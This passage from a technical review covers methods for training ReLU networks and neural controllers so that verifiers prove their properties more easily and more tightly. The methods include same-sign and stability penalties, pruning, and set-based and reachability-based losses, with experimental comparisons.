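They drew 200 test images at random and ran the verifier Fast-and-Complete on those that each network classified correctly. As they gave the sign penalty more weight, the share of verified images rose, reaching about 90% for the two-layer networks. Accuracy usually fell, most noticeably in the five-layer network, but a small penalty achieved much of the increase in verified images with little loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network followed the same trend, with more variation between random seeds. When they combined the sign penalty with a penalty on interval widths, the five-layer network's results also varied greatly between seeds once the sign penalty became too strong.

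An image counted as verified if the program finished in time, even if it found a counterexample, so a fragile network could score well. To check for this, Lin and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with a gradient-based search and found that the sign penalty alone made the networks more robust. When they added the interval penalty, the MNIST networks lost some robustness.

It is less clear that the signs caused the improvement. The penalty also shrinks positive weights, and the networks were compared with ones trained without it, not with ones trained at γ = 0.5, which would penalise both signs equally. The theorem also describes only part of the verifier's error, because the verifier uses intervals only to bound the input of each ReLU. It then applies linear programming, which keeps many of the dependencies that intervals lose.

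Lin and colleagues left closed-loop tests to future work. They expect same-sign weights to help reachability tools that build a Taylor model for each neuron, since these tools propagate the remainders by interval analysis. They also warn that closed-loop verification will probably fail if the controller is not robust, even if the network itself is easy to verify.

Same-sign weights cannot remove the cancellation between controller and plant. In the earlier example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x, the controller has a single weight, so its computed output range is exact. The computed interval of states still grows at every step.

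### What the full constraint forbids

A ReLU network with only non-negative weights can represent only functions that are non-decreasing and convex in its inputs, whatever its biases. Each hidden neuron computes the larger of zero and a weighted sum. A sum of convex terms with non-negative weights is convex, and taking the larger of that sum and zero preserves convexity.

Many controllers don't fit this description. A feedback controller usually pushes harder to the left the further the system is to the right, so its output is a decreasing function of position. Reversing the sign of the input makes the function increasing, but this doesn't help a controller that has to steer left to pass an obstacle and right to return to its path. Even a controller with limited force, which returns −x between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range, is neither convex nor concave.

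The same-sign theorem is less restrictive than the penalty, because it allows different signs in different layers. The network

u = ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + 1)) − 1

computes the limited-force controller exactly. Its three weights are 1, −1 and 1, so every layer is same-sign and interval analysis is exact. Lin and colleagues mention mixing positive and negative layers as a possible improvement, but they did not test it.

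Another way to represent more functions is to subtract one non-decreasing network from another, as Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) do in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. To bound Φ₊ − Φ₋ over a box, a program evaluates both parts at the lowest corner a and the highest corner b:

Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b) ≤ output ≤ Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a).

This takes two ordinary passes through the network. Interval analysis gives the same bounds, but took about ten times as long in their tests.

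The subtraction loosens the bounds again, because the two terms are bounded separately even though they depend on the same input. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Writing it as x minus 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives the bounds [−2, 2]. Writing it as min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1], which is still twice as wide as the true range. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is at least the total amount by which the function rises and falls, which is 2 here, so no other split into two non-decreasing functions gives tighter bounds.

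They also penalise the width of the bounds during training. Without this penalty, the bounds on a simple test function were 1.8 times as wide as the true range. A small penalty reduced this to 1.02 times without lowering accuracy. With eight layers, the bounds were 5% too wide, compared with 26% for CROWN, a linear bound propagation method that took 256 times as long. With two layers, the bounds were on average 5.9 times as wide as the true range, while zonotope bounds for an ordinary network of the same depth were 1.08 times as wide. These loose bounds on shallow networks are a drawback for control, where networks are often shallow.

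Fingerhut and colleagues tested regression tasks and learned models of physical systems, but not controllers. For a system of water tanks, they applied an eight-layer model repeatedly to predict the state over several time steps. Its enclosure stayed close to the simulated states, while the zonotope enclosure of an ordinary network grew very large. The tanks are a favourable case because their true dynamics preserve the order of states, so if one starting state has higher water levels than another, its levels stay higher.

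### Unstable ReLUs and case splits

Exact verifiers for ReLU networks do not approximate the activation function. They often translate the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

The constraints force y = z when a is 1 and y = 0 when a is 0. A stable ReLU needs no such variable, since the same one of these equations holds over the whole input set. With N unstable ReLUs, the solver may have to consider up to 2^N combinations, though it can usually rule out many of them together. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN start with approximate bounds and split an unstable ReLU into its two cases if the bounds are too loose.

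The signs of the weights also affect this method. If the goal is to find the smallest output, a ReLU with a positive coefficient adds a convex term, which linear programming can handle without a 0–1 variable. *SART* (2026) rewrites ReLUs with absolute values and uses the signs of their coefficients in this way, which roughly halves the number of 0–1 variables.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, introduced a penalty on unstable ReLUs. They point out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 are unstable is probably easier to verify than one with 200 that are all unstable. During training, the program takes a small box around each training input, uses interval analysis to compute the bounds l and u for every ReLU, and adds

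−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the loss. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. For a strongly unstable neuron, it is close to 1. Interval bounds are too wide, so the penalty also acts on some neurons that are in fact stable, but it never overlooks an unstable one.

The table shows their results for a small MNIST network when each pixel can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row adds a technique to those above it.

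| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19% | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 505 | 82.2% | 22 s |
| + removal of weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 503 | 89.1% | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 91.6% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 94.3% | 0.5 s |

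The time limit was an hour per image for the first network and two minutes for the others, so the times in the first two rows are not strictly comparable. Between the last two rows, which are comparable, verification became 13 times faster and accuracy fell by 0.26 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the stability penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1% to 20.3%, but test accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%.

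### Smaller weights can leave the same neurons unstable

A ReLU is unstable if its input range contains zero, whatever the size of the range. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −2, a bias of 0.3, and two inputs in [−0.1, 0.1] gives the ReLU an input range of [−0.2, 0.8]. Halving the weights and the bias halves this range to [−0.1, 0.4], which still contains zero.

Multiplying all the weights and biases in a layer by a positive number c also leaves the same neurons unstable, because every input range in the layer is multiplied by c. The layer's outputs are multiplied by c too, so the same neurons in later layers stay unstable if the biases there are also multiplied by c.

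Norms can therefore fall while the number of possible case splits stays the same. Scaling a classifier's outputs in this way doesn't change which one is largest, so verification is just as hard as before. Scaling a controller's outputs narrows the range of control inputs, which may allow a proof with fewer splits, but it also weakens the controller. Multiplying the next layer's weights by 1/c to compensate leaves the controller and its enclosure unchanged.

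Halving only the weights and keeping the bias at 0.3 gives the neuron a range of [0.05, 0.55], which makes it stable. Norm penalties that exclude the biases can therefore reduce instability, depending on the bias values. Increasing the bias from 0.3 to 0.5 with the original weights also stabilises the neuron, giving it a range of [0, 1].

Xiao and colleagues' penalty falls when an unstable neuron's range shrinks around zero, even if the neuron stays unstable. It is 0 for the range [−1, 1] and −0.76 for [−0.1, 0.1]. A stable range such as [0.5, 2.5] gives −0.98, so shrinking alone achieves most of the possible reduction. The penalty is also nearly flat for strongly unstable neurons, and at [−3, 3] its gradient is too small to do much to stabilise the neuron.

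### Later stability penalties

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a more recent penalty that does not require computing bounds. The method compares the inputs to each layer's ReLUs for a training image and for a slightly changed version of it. A gradient search looks for the change that makes these inputs differ most, and training penalises differences between them.

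The cosine of the angle between the two vectors of ReLU inputs measures their similarity. Multiplying both vectors by the same positive number does not change the angle, so shrinking a layer does not increase the similarity. But the cosine can miss a neuron switching on or off when its input is small. The vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.9998, even though the second neuron is on for the first vector and off for the second.

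Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images with a two-minute limit per image. The table compares their penalty with that of Xiao and colleagues.

| Parameters | Largest pixel change | Stable ReLUs, Xiao | Stable ReLUs, Liu | Verified, Xiao | Verified, Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 million | 0.1 | 68.0% | 84.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
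| 0.16 million | 0.2 | 25.2% | 64.5% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| 0.16 million | 0.3 | 2.4% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 60.1% |
| 1.9 million | 0.1 | 48.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% | 96.6% |
| 1.9 million | 0.2 | 4.3% | 68.7% | 1.5% | 46.3% |
| 1.9 million | 0.3 | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Test accuracy was between 98.8% and 99.3% for all four networks. The last row shows that a high share of stable neurons is not always enough for verification to succeed. More than half the ReLUs in the larger network were stable, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any images.

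The comparison probably understates what the older penalty can do. Xiao and colleagues themselves proved robustness for 80.7% of images at a pixel change of 0.3, using an older verifier with the same time limit. Their network also had an L1 penalty and pruning, and its test accuracy was lower, at 97.3%. The two penalties also work well together. For the larger network at a pixel change of 0.2, training with both raised the share of images verified by 87 percentage points and lowered accuracy by half a point, compared with the older penalty alone.

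In a broader comparison, *Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) combined three ways of stabilising neurons with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, and tested the resulting 18 methods with three verifiers. The verifiers solved up to five times as many problems and ran up to 14 times as fast, without a loss of network accuracy. Two of the methods were new. Bias shaping adjusts only the biases of the unstable neurons that are closest to being stable. Stable pruning removes such neurons and then trains the network further to compensate.

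Verifiers can also find more stable neurons without retraining. Once a verifier has split some ReLUs, each case covers only part of the input set, and other neurons may be stable on that part. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) detects these neurons during verification and leaves the network unchanged. As verifiers get better at this, stability penalties may add less benefit.

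### L1 penalties and pruning

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. At each training step, it moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, rather than by the same fraction as in weight decay, so it can reduce small weights to zero. Fewer nonzero weights mean fewer terms in the verifier's constraints.

The L1 penalty also narrows intervals. The largest row sum of absolute weights in a matrix limits how much interval analysis can widen a box, and the penalty shrinks the sum of all absolute weights, which is at least as large. This may explain why the L1 penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by two-thirds in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where the solving time fell from 2,970 to 22 seconds. Removing the tiny weights afterwards roughly halved the solving time but left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. Sparsity alone therefore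 seems to have had a modest effect, and most of the gain from the L1 penalty probably came from stability.

Pruning results are consistent with this. *Verification of Neural Networks: Enhancing Scalability through Pruning* (2020) compares removing individual weights with removing whole neurons. Before pruning, exact verifiers mostly failed within ten minutes on networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections. Removing neurons helped every verifier, and with some settings all the networks became verifiable. Removing weights helped only small networks, and only at high rates such as 90%. This makes sense, because a verifier may still need a case split for a neuron that has lost some of its weights, but not for one that has been removed.

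Pruning can also take the verifier into account. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) start with a trained classifier and solve a linear program for each layer in turn. The program minimises the sum of the absolute weights and biases under three conditions, which must hold for every input in a validation set:

- Each ReLU stays on or off as before.
- The layer's outputs change by no more than a chosen tolerance.
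- The network's classification stays the same.

On MNIST, verifiers could prove robustness for up to 76 times as many images with the pruned network as with the original, and up to 46 times as many as after ordinary pruning of small weights. For networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, the gains over the original were up to 24-fold and 34-fold respectively. The ratios are this large partly because verifiers could prove very little about some of the original networks. The conditions hold only for the validation inputs, so the pruned network may behave differently on other inputs and needs its own proof.

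### Evidence from controllers

*OVERT* (2021) presents a verifier that translates both the plant and a ReLU controller into a mixed-integer program. One of its benchmarks is a cart on a spring, which a rotating weight has to steady. Its three controllers each have three hidden layers, with 25, 50 or 100 neurons per layer, and the two smaller ones learned to imitate the largest. Computing the reachable sets over 15 steps took less than 4 minutes for the smallest controller and more than 18 hours for the largest. Another verifier, NNV, timed out after 12 hours even on the smallest. By step 8, the ReLUs had increased the number of polytopes it was tracking to nearly 2 million.

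*OVERT* also contains a rare test of an L1 penalty on a controller's hidden-layer weights. The network was about the size of the smallest controller, and computing its reachable sets was significantly faster with the penalty. The trial was brief, had no published figures, and did not examine how the penalty affected control performance.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) proposes a way to make a proof about a pruned controller also hold for the original controller. The method replaces the original with a smaller network, uses reachability analysis to bound the difference between their outputs, and verifies the closed loop with the smaller network. The bound plays the same role as the maximum copying error in distillation.

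Xiao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their stability penalties on image classifiers, where the verifier examines a box of known size around each image. In a closed loop, the box at each step is the current enclosure, whose size depends on the verifier and on all earlier steps. A penalty based on small boxes may leave many neurons unstable once the enclosure has grown. A penalty based on one large box can restrict the controller too much. A ReLU that is stable over the whole operating region is either zero or linear there, and if every ReLU is stable there, the controller is linear. A linear controller may be able to hold a pendulum upright, but not to steer a car around an obstacle.

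## Penalising the size of the computed set during training

Norm limits, same-sign weights and stable ReLUs tend to make enclosures smaller indirectly. A more direct method is to compute an enclosure at every training step and add its size to the loss. The width of an interval or a zonotope depends on the weights through multiplications, additions and absolute values, so backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, can calculate how much each weight affects the width. Gradient descent then reduces the width along with the task loss. A weight-norm penalty is a substitute for this calculation that takes less computation.

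### Interval bounds as a loss

Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues used to train image classifiers, applies interval analysis to a small box around each training input and minimises the worst loss within the computed output interval. The same idea works for a controller that learns to copy a reference. If the reference returns t and the controller's output interval has centre c and radius r, the worst squared error is

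(|c − t| + r)² = (c − t)² + 2r|c − t| + r².

Here (c − t)² is the ordinary copying error, and the other two terms penalise the width of the interval. A controller that copies the reference perfectly at the centre still has a loss of r², so training continues to narrow the interval.

This penalty can remove over-approximation error that a spectral-norm penalty leaves in place. For example, the earlier network computes x₁ as half the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which doubles the width of the interval. A penalty on the computed width pulls all four incoming weights towards zero at the same rate. The task loss keeps the two weights on x₁ from shrinking, but the two weights on x₂ cancel, so they can shrink together without changing the output. Once they reach zero, both neurons compute x₁ and the interval is exact. Neither layer's spectral norm changes, so a spectral-norm penalty would be the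 same for both versions.

Interval bounds can be far too wide, especially for the random weights at the start of training, so the penalty can greatly overstate how sensitive the network is. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) notes that such errors can over-regularise a network and lead to poor performance. A controller may lower the penalty most easily by reacting less to the state.

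A method called SABR reduces this problem by propagating a smaller box than the verifier will use later. According to Koller and colleagues, this has given state-of-the-art robustness, but verifying the resulting networks involves repeatedly splitting the verification problem, which can take exponential time.

### A gradient for each point of the output set

Koller and colleagues wanted networks that a fast verifier can handle without splitting. They enclose the outputs in a zonotope, which is usually much tighter than an interval.

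A linear layer multiplies the centre and all the generators by its weight matrix, which is exact. For an unstable ReLU with an input range from l < 0 to u > 0, the program multiplies the existing generators by the slope u/(u − l) and adds a new generator for the approximation error. If the input is a, with a between −1 and 1, the slope is 0.5 and the output becomes

0.25 + 0.5a + 0.25b,

where b is a new factor between −1 and 1. This set runs from −0.5 to 1, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. In exchange, later layers can still cancel the part that depends on a.

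The earlier method DiffAI also used zonotopes in training, but only to find the worst output, from which it computed a single gradient. Koller and colleagues instead compute a gradient set, which has a different gradient for each point of the output set. Each gradient has two parts. The first is the same for every point and moves the set towards the target. The second points away from the centre of the set and grows with the distance from it, so gradient descent, which steps against the gradient, pulls the points inwards.

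Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for regression, in which a network has to return a number. Its loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln(diameter),

where c is the centre of the output set, y the target, ε the radius of the input box and η a weight. The diameter is twice the sum of the generators' absolute values. Suppose the output set is [0.4, 0.8], with one generator of 0.2, and the target is 0.5. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the gradient is 0.1 for the centre and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the generator. It is therefore 0.6 at the top of the set and −0.4 at the bottom. If the program could adjust the outputs directly, a step of size 0.1 would change the set to [0.44, 0.74]. With the interval loss, only the upper end would move, because the worst error depends on that end alone.

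Wendl and colleagues motivate the logarithm with probability theory. If every output in the set is equally likely, the probability density is 1 divided by the diameter, and its negative logarithm is ln(diameter). The logarithm makes the penalty depend on relative changes, so halving the diameter lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the set is large or small. The penalty also has no lower limit, because ln(diameter) goes to minus infinity as the diameter goes to zero. The output set of a controller that ignored the state completely would have a diameter of zero, so only the task loss prevents this outcome.

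The penalty shrinks the generators that come from the input, which represent the network's real sensitivity, as well as those that ReLUs add, which represent approximation error. It therefore favours switching neurons off over keeping them on, which makes the controller less responsive. The stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues does not have this bias. For example, moving a neuron's input range from [−1, 1] to either [−0.1, 1.9] or [−1.9, 0.1] brings the neuron equally close to being stable, but the first move increases the width of its output zonotope from 1.5 to about 2, while the second reduces it to about 0.2.

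### Set-based reinforcement learning

Wendl and colleagues built this loss into DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two networks. The actor is the controller. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the total future reward, in which later rewards count for less. Their version assumes that each measured state variable can be wrong by up to ε:

1. The program takes the current state, forms the box of all possible measurements and passes it through the actor, which gives a set of actions.
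2. It adds exploration noise, applies the centre of the action set to the plant, and stores the action set, the reward and the next state.
3. It draws a random batch of stored steps. For each one, it calculates a target y by adding the reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state, and trains the critic with the loss above.
4. It updates the actor. The centre of the action set moves in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, as in ordinary DDPG, while the generators shrink.

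The method has two variants. The actor-only variant trains the critic as usual and penalises the size of the action set. With the paper's settings of η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 for the actor, halving the range of an action counts the same as a gain of 0.69 units in estimated total reward. The actor-critic variant also passes the action set through the critic and penalises the range of estimated rewards. A parameter ω between 0 and 1 controls how much weight the action set gets.

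The experiments used four simulated systems with two to six state variables: a drone that moves only up and down, an inverted pendulum, a vehicle that has to drive around an obstacle, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. All actors had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 ReLUs, and each method ran with five random seeds. The baselines were standard DDPG, three kinds of adversarial training on harmful measurement errors, and RORL, which smooths the controller with adversarial examples.

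Wendl and colleagues compared the controllers by certified reward, a lower limit on the total reward that holds for every permitted sequence of measurement errors. The reward at each step is the negative weighted distance from a target state. If the enclosure of a single state variable is centred 0.1 from the target and is 0.4 wide, the state can be at most 0.3 away, so the certified reward for that step is −0.3. The total is therefore lower if the controller is slow to reach the target or if the enclosure is wide.

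The set-based controllers could be verified for measurement errors up to nine times as large as the other methods could handle. Their certified reward also declined more slowly on all the systems as the errors grew. On the vertical drone, verification succeeded for errors of 0.15, although training had used errors of only 0.1.

None of the three adversarial training methods improved the certified reward, although two of the resulting controllers did better than the standard one against the attack used in their own training. An attack tests one measurement error at a time, whereas the certified reward depends on an enclosure that adversarial training never computes.

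The actor-only variant had the best certified reward for large measurement errors but could do worse than standard training when errors were small or absent. For instance, its vertical drone flew more slowly and reached the target later. Intermediate values of ω recovered much of the certified reward at small errors and were still far more robust than standard training at large ones. This makes sense because the critic's output range is wide only where a different action would change the reward, so penalising that range still lets the actor react strongly elsewhere.

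A stronger penalty on the actor (a larger η) slightly lowered the certified reward near zero error and raised it at large errors, but very large values slowed training or prevented it from converging. For the critic, η = 0.01 worked best. With η = 1, the critic's estimates hardly varied, so they gave the actor little guidance. Values below 0.01 also lowered the certified reward. The results were similar when Wendl and colleagues replaced DDPG with TD3, a later algorithm that trains two critics.

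Training used zonotopes from the tool CORA, so the controllers might have been easy to verify only with that tool. Wendl and colleagues therefore ran three other tools on the vehicle task.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 s |

All four tools verified the set-based controller, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach also verified the standard one. CORA verified the set-based controller 213 times faster than the standard one, while CROWN-Reach was only 6 times faster. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the enclosures used in training, though this comparison covers only one task.

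The factor of nine doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from lower over-approximation error, because the certified reward also depends on the size of the true reachable set. That set is smaller when the controller reacts less to measurement errors. Wendl and colleagues say that their method reduces both the over-approximation error and the true reachable set.

### What a one-step penalty misses

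A penalty on the size of the action set accounts for only a single pass through the controller, not for how the plant responds or how errors accumulate.

In the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −kx, suppose each measurement can be wrong by up to ε. The action set for a known state has a width of 2kε, so a penalty on it always favours a smaller gain k. The states, however, can be up to r from zero, where r follows

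r⁺ = |1.2 − k|·r + kε.

The radius r settles at 3ε for k = 0.3 and at 1.4ε for k = 0.7. The weaker controller (k = 0.3) has a narrower action set (0.6ε compared with 1.4ε), but its reachable set ends up more than twice as wide. In reinforcement learning, the reward partly corrects for this because a weak controller takes longer to reach the target.

A penalty on the reachable set over many steps includes the plant, so it can favour a controller that pulls trajectories together, but only if the enclosure keeps the dependency between the state and the control input. Without measurement errors, the true growth factor per step is |1.2 − k|, which is smallest at k = 1.2. Plain interval analysis ignores the dependency and gives a factor of 1.2 + k, which is smallest at k = 0, so the penalty then favours no control.

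Long horizons also make the penalty numerically unstable. With plain intervals, k = 0.7 and a starting width of 0.1, the computed widths over 24 time steps add up to about one million. The derivative of this sum with respect to k is about 12 million, so a single gradient step could change the controller drastically. Over a single time step, the width is 0.19 and the derivative is 0.1. Enclosures that keep dependencies grow more slowly, but they can also become very large early in training, when the controller is still poor.

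### Penalties on the closed-loop reachable set

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, by Keyi Shen and Glen Chou, presents DiffReach, a tool that runs on graphics processors and can compute gradients through the analysis of a whole closed loop. DiffReach encloses the states in Taylor models. The number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model varies, which suits graphics processors badly, so DiffReach keeps only a constant, the linear terms and, optionally, the products of these terms with time, and puts everything else into the interval remainder. For the controller, it uses CROWN and forces the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. This gives another linear Taylor model, so linear dependencies are preserved from the controller to the plant and from one step to the next. Earlier tools that combined the two methods typically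 converted the Taylor model to an interval before analysing the network.

The training objective is

task loss + λ · average of ln(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all time steps and state variables. In the interval example above, the logarithm reduces the derivative from 12 million to about 12. Adding 1 to V gives the penalty a minimum of zero, so unlike ln(diameter), it does not offer an unlimited reward for shrinking a set that is already tiny.

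Shen and Chou found that training could still become unstable with long horizons and large initial sets, because early controllers produced huge enclosures. To avoid this, they use a curriculum that starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it on a logarithmic schedule. Meanwhile, the radius of the initial set shrinks from a large value to the one that the final controller has to handle. Training can start with a large radius because even a large set has little time to grow over a single step.

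The test systems were a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The quadrotor's controller, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, learned to imitate a simple classical controller. For the block, the plant was also a trained network. On 1,000 random initial sets, the penalty made the enclosures much tighter and the tracking errors only slightly larger. The enclosures also came much closer to boxes drawn around simulated trajectories, which give a lower bound on the size of the true set.

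Using this penalty to train a plant model, rather than a controller, risks shrinking the enclosure by making the model less sensitive than the real system. The proof would then cover a system that is easier to control than the real one. Shen and Chou's comparison with simulated trajectories of the true dynamics is therefore an important check, but it covers only sampled behaviour, and they note that the guarantees apply to the learned model.

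The benefit may not extend far beyond the horizon used in training. Shen and Chou extended the quadrotor analysis to five times the original horizon and measured the ratio of the enclosure's volume to that of densely sampled states. The median ratio for the controller rose from 1.9 to 18.6. This figure understates the problem because it excludes the 42% of trajectories whose enclosures became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight parts lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

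They also tested the models in a planner. When disturbances were small, planning worked about equally well with and without the penalty. When disturbances were large, planning succeeded much less often with models trained without the penalty, especially for the quadrotor. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced the system's real sensitivity and not just the over-approximation error.

In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train a controller from enclosures alone, without rewards or a reference controller to imitate. At each training step, the program applies CROWN to the controller and plant together, encloses the result in a box and repeats this over the whole horizon. The loss is a weighted sum of terms that pull the boxes' centres towards the goal, penalise overlap with obstacles, reward overlap with the goal and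 penalise volume.

In the main test, a vehicle had to reach a goal in 24 steps and avoid two obstacles. A linear controller trained this way reached the goal, and its sampled trajectories avoided the obstacles, but its boxes did not. When the controller was a network with three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, the boxes also avoided the obstacles, so CROWN alone could prove it safe. The method also worked for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps.

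A second test comes closer than most to isolating the effect on over-approximation error. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for the vehicle that differed only in the weight on the volume, which was 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. The sampled trajectories were almost the same for both, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. The true reachable sets had barely changed, so nearly all the improvement must have been a reduction in over-approximation error. However, they compared only one pair of controllers and judged the result from plots.

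Volume can also be a misleading measure of size. A box of 0.3 by 0.3 has the same area as one of 0.01 by 9, but the longer box is far more likely to hit an obstacle. Adding up the widths, as DiffReach does, avoids this problem, but the sum depends on the units of the state variables.

Chaudhury and colleagues can also train for safety over unlimited time. They penalise the change between successive boxes late in the run. In one test, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so every trajectory that enters the earlier box stays there forever. That box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal was a square with sides of 1 unit, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside.

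### Penalising only the unsafe part

*Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) penalises the overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe states instead of the enclosure's size, because a safety proof does not need a tight enclosure everywhere. The method starts with a robot controller trained on safe example trajectories, divides the safe region into cells, and uses interval bound propagation to enclose the states that the robot can reach from each cell in one step. During retraining, it splits cells whose enclosures overlap with unsafe states and can merge others.

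Checking one step is enough because the cells cover every safe state. If no cell's enclosure leaves the safe region, the robot can never leave it. This avoids accumulating errors over many steps, but the number of cells can rise steeply with the number of state variables. If some enclosures still extend outside the safe region after training, the size of the overlap is a worst-case limit on how far the robot can stray, and its location shows where this could happen.

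*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) also penalises overlap, but with exact sets. A hybrid zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope with linear constraints and factors that can only be −1 or 1, so it can represent the output set of a ReLU network exactly. Each neuron adds one of these two-valued factors, four ordinary factors and three constraints.

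Their loss is 1 − r, where r is the smallest factor by which the program can scale the input set so that its outputs touch the unsafe region. If r is 0.8, the outputs overlap the unsafe region, and the input set would have to shrink by more than 20% to avoid it. If r is above 1, the network is safe. In one test, they began with a poor controller for a simple system with two state variables and a non-convex safe region. After 625 training steps, which took 13 seconds, the program proved that the system can never leave the region.

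That controller had only three hidden neurons, and training was very sensitive to its settings. It failed to find a safe controller with a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser. Exact sets have no over-approximation error for training to reduce, so this method works by changing what the controller does. A different tool that uses looser sets might still fail to verify the result.

### Training time

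Computing an enclosure at every training iteration takes far more calculations than verifying the finished controller once. Chaudhury and colleagues trained their vehicle controller for 20,000 iterations of 24 steps each, which required about 480,000 CROWN calculations, compared with 24 for the final proof.

Differentiable enclosures provide gradients without repeated runs of the analysis. An earlier method estimated the gradients numerically by changing parameters and running the analysis again. It took 188 seconds to train a controller for a Van der Pol oscillator, compared with 45 seconds for the method of Chaudhury and colleagues. The earlier method also failed to train a good controller for the vehicle.

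Wendl and colleagues measured how long every ten episodes (simulated runs) of training took. The table also includes Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that no existing tool can verify. They timed Hopper on a different computer, so times can be compared only within a row.

| System | Standard | Actor-only penalty | Actor-critic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 1.6 s | 2.8 s | 7.9 s |
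| Pendulum | 1.8 s | 2.9 s | 7.7 s |
| Vehicle | 2.4 s | 4.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Hopper | 44.7 s | 343.6 s | not tested |

On the three small systems, the actor-only penalty made training 1.6 to 1.9 times as long, and the actor-critic penalty made it 4 to 5 times as long. Every neuron can add a generator, so the sets grow as they pass through the networks, and the actor-critic variant also has to store whole action sets in memory. On Hopper, the actor-only penalty made training almost eight times as long, which suggests that the overhead could be substantial on larger tasks, although Wendl and colleagues call the increase moderate. They could only test the Hopper controller with attacks and random noise, which it withstood better than the baselines did.

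Faster verification can make up for the extra training time. For the vehicle, the actor-only penalty added about 400 seconds over 2,000 training episodes, and a single verification with CORA then took 421 seconds less.

Exact sets scale worse with network size. A training step in Chung and Kousik's method took 0.14 seconds with 60 neurons, 1.2 seconds with 120 and 11.9 seconds with 240. At 240 neurons, computing the gradient took up 98% of the training time. An earlier exact method took 320 seconds per step with 20 neurons and timed out with 30.

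### Why tighter bounds do not always train better networks

The tightest enclosure does not necessarily give the best training signal, even though it contains the least error. SABR achieved its results with intervals, which are looser than zonotopes, and its boxes are too small to cover all the inputs that the final proof has to cover. A training loss does not have to be a valid bound, provided that a sound verifier checks the finished network.

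A tight bound can also have poor gradients. Chung and Kousik's exact measure of overlap is the solution of a mixed-integer program. This solution may stay the same when the weights change slightly and then jump, so its gradient is often zero or undefined. They train with a looser version, in which the two-valued factors can take any value between the two, and run the exact check every five steps.

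Linear bound propagation can produce similar jumps. A common rule sets the slope of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if the positive part of its input range is longer than the negative part, and to 0 otherwise. The table shows how this rule affects the computed output width of a single neuron when a small change in the bias shifts its input range.

| Input range | Interval analysis | Linear bounds with this rule | Zonotope |
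|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.01, 0.99] | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| [−0.99, 1.01] | 1.01 | 2.00 | 1.51 |

With this rule, a shift of 0.02 doubles the computed width, and the gradient on either side of the jump does not reflect it. The rule keeps the area between the two lines small, which often gives tighter bounds for a whole network, but it makes the loss discontinuous. The zonotope is looser than interval analysis for this one neuron, but its width changes smoothly.

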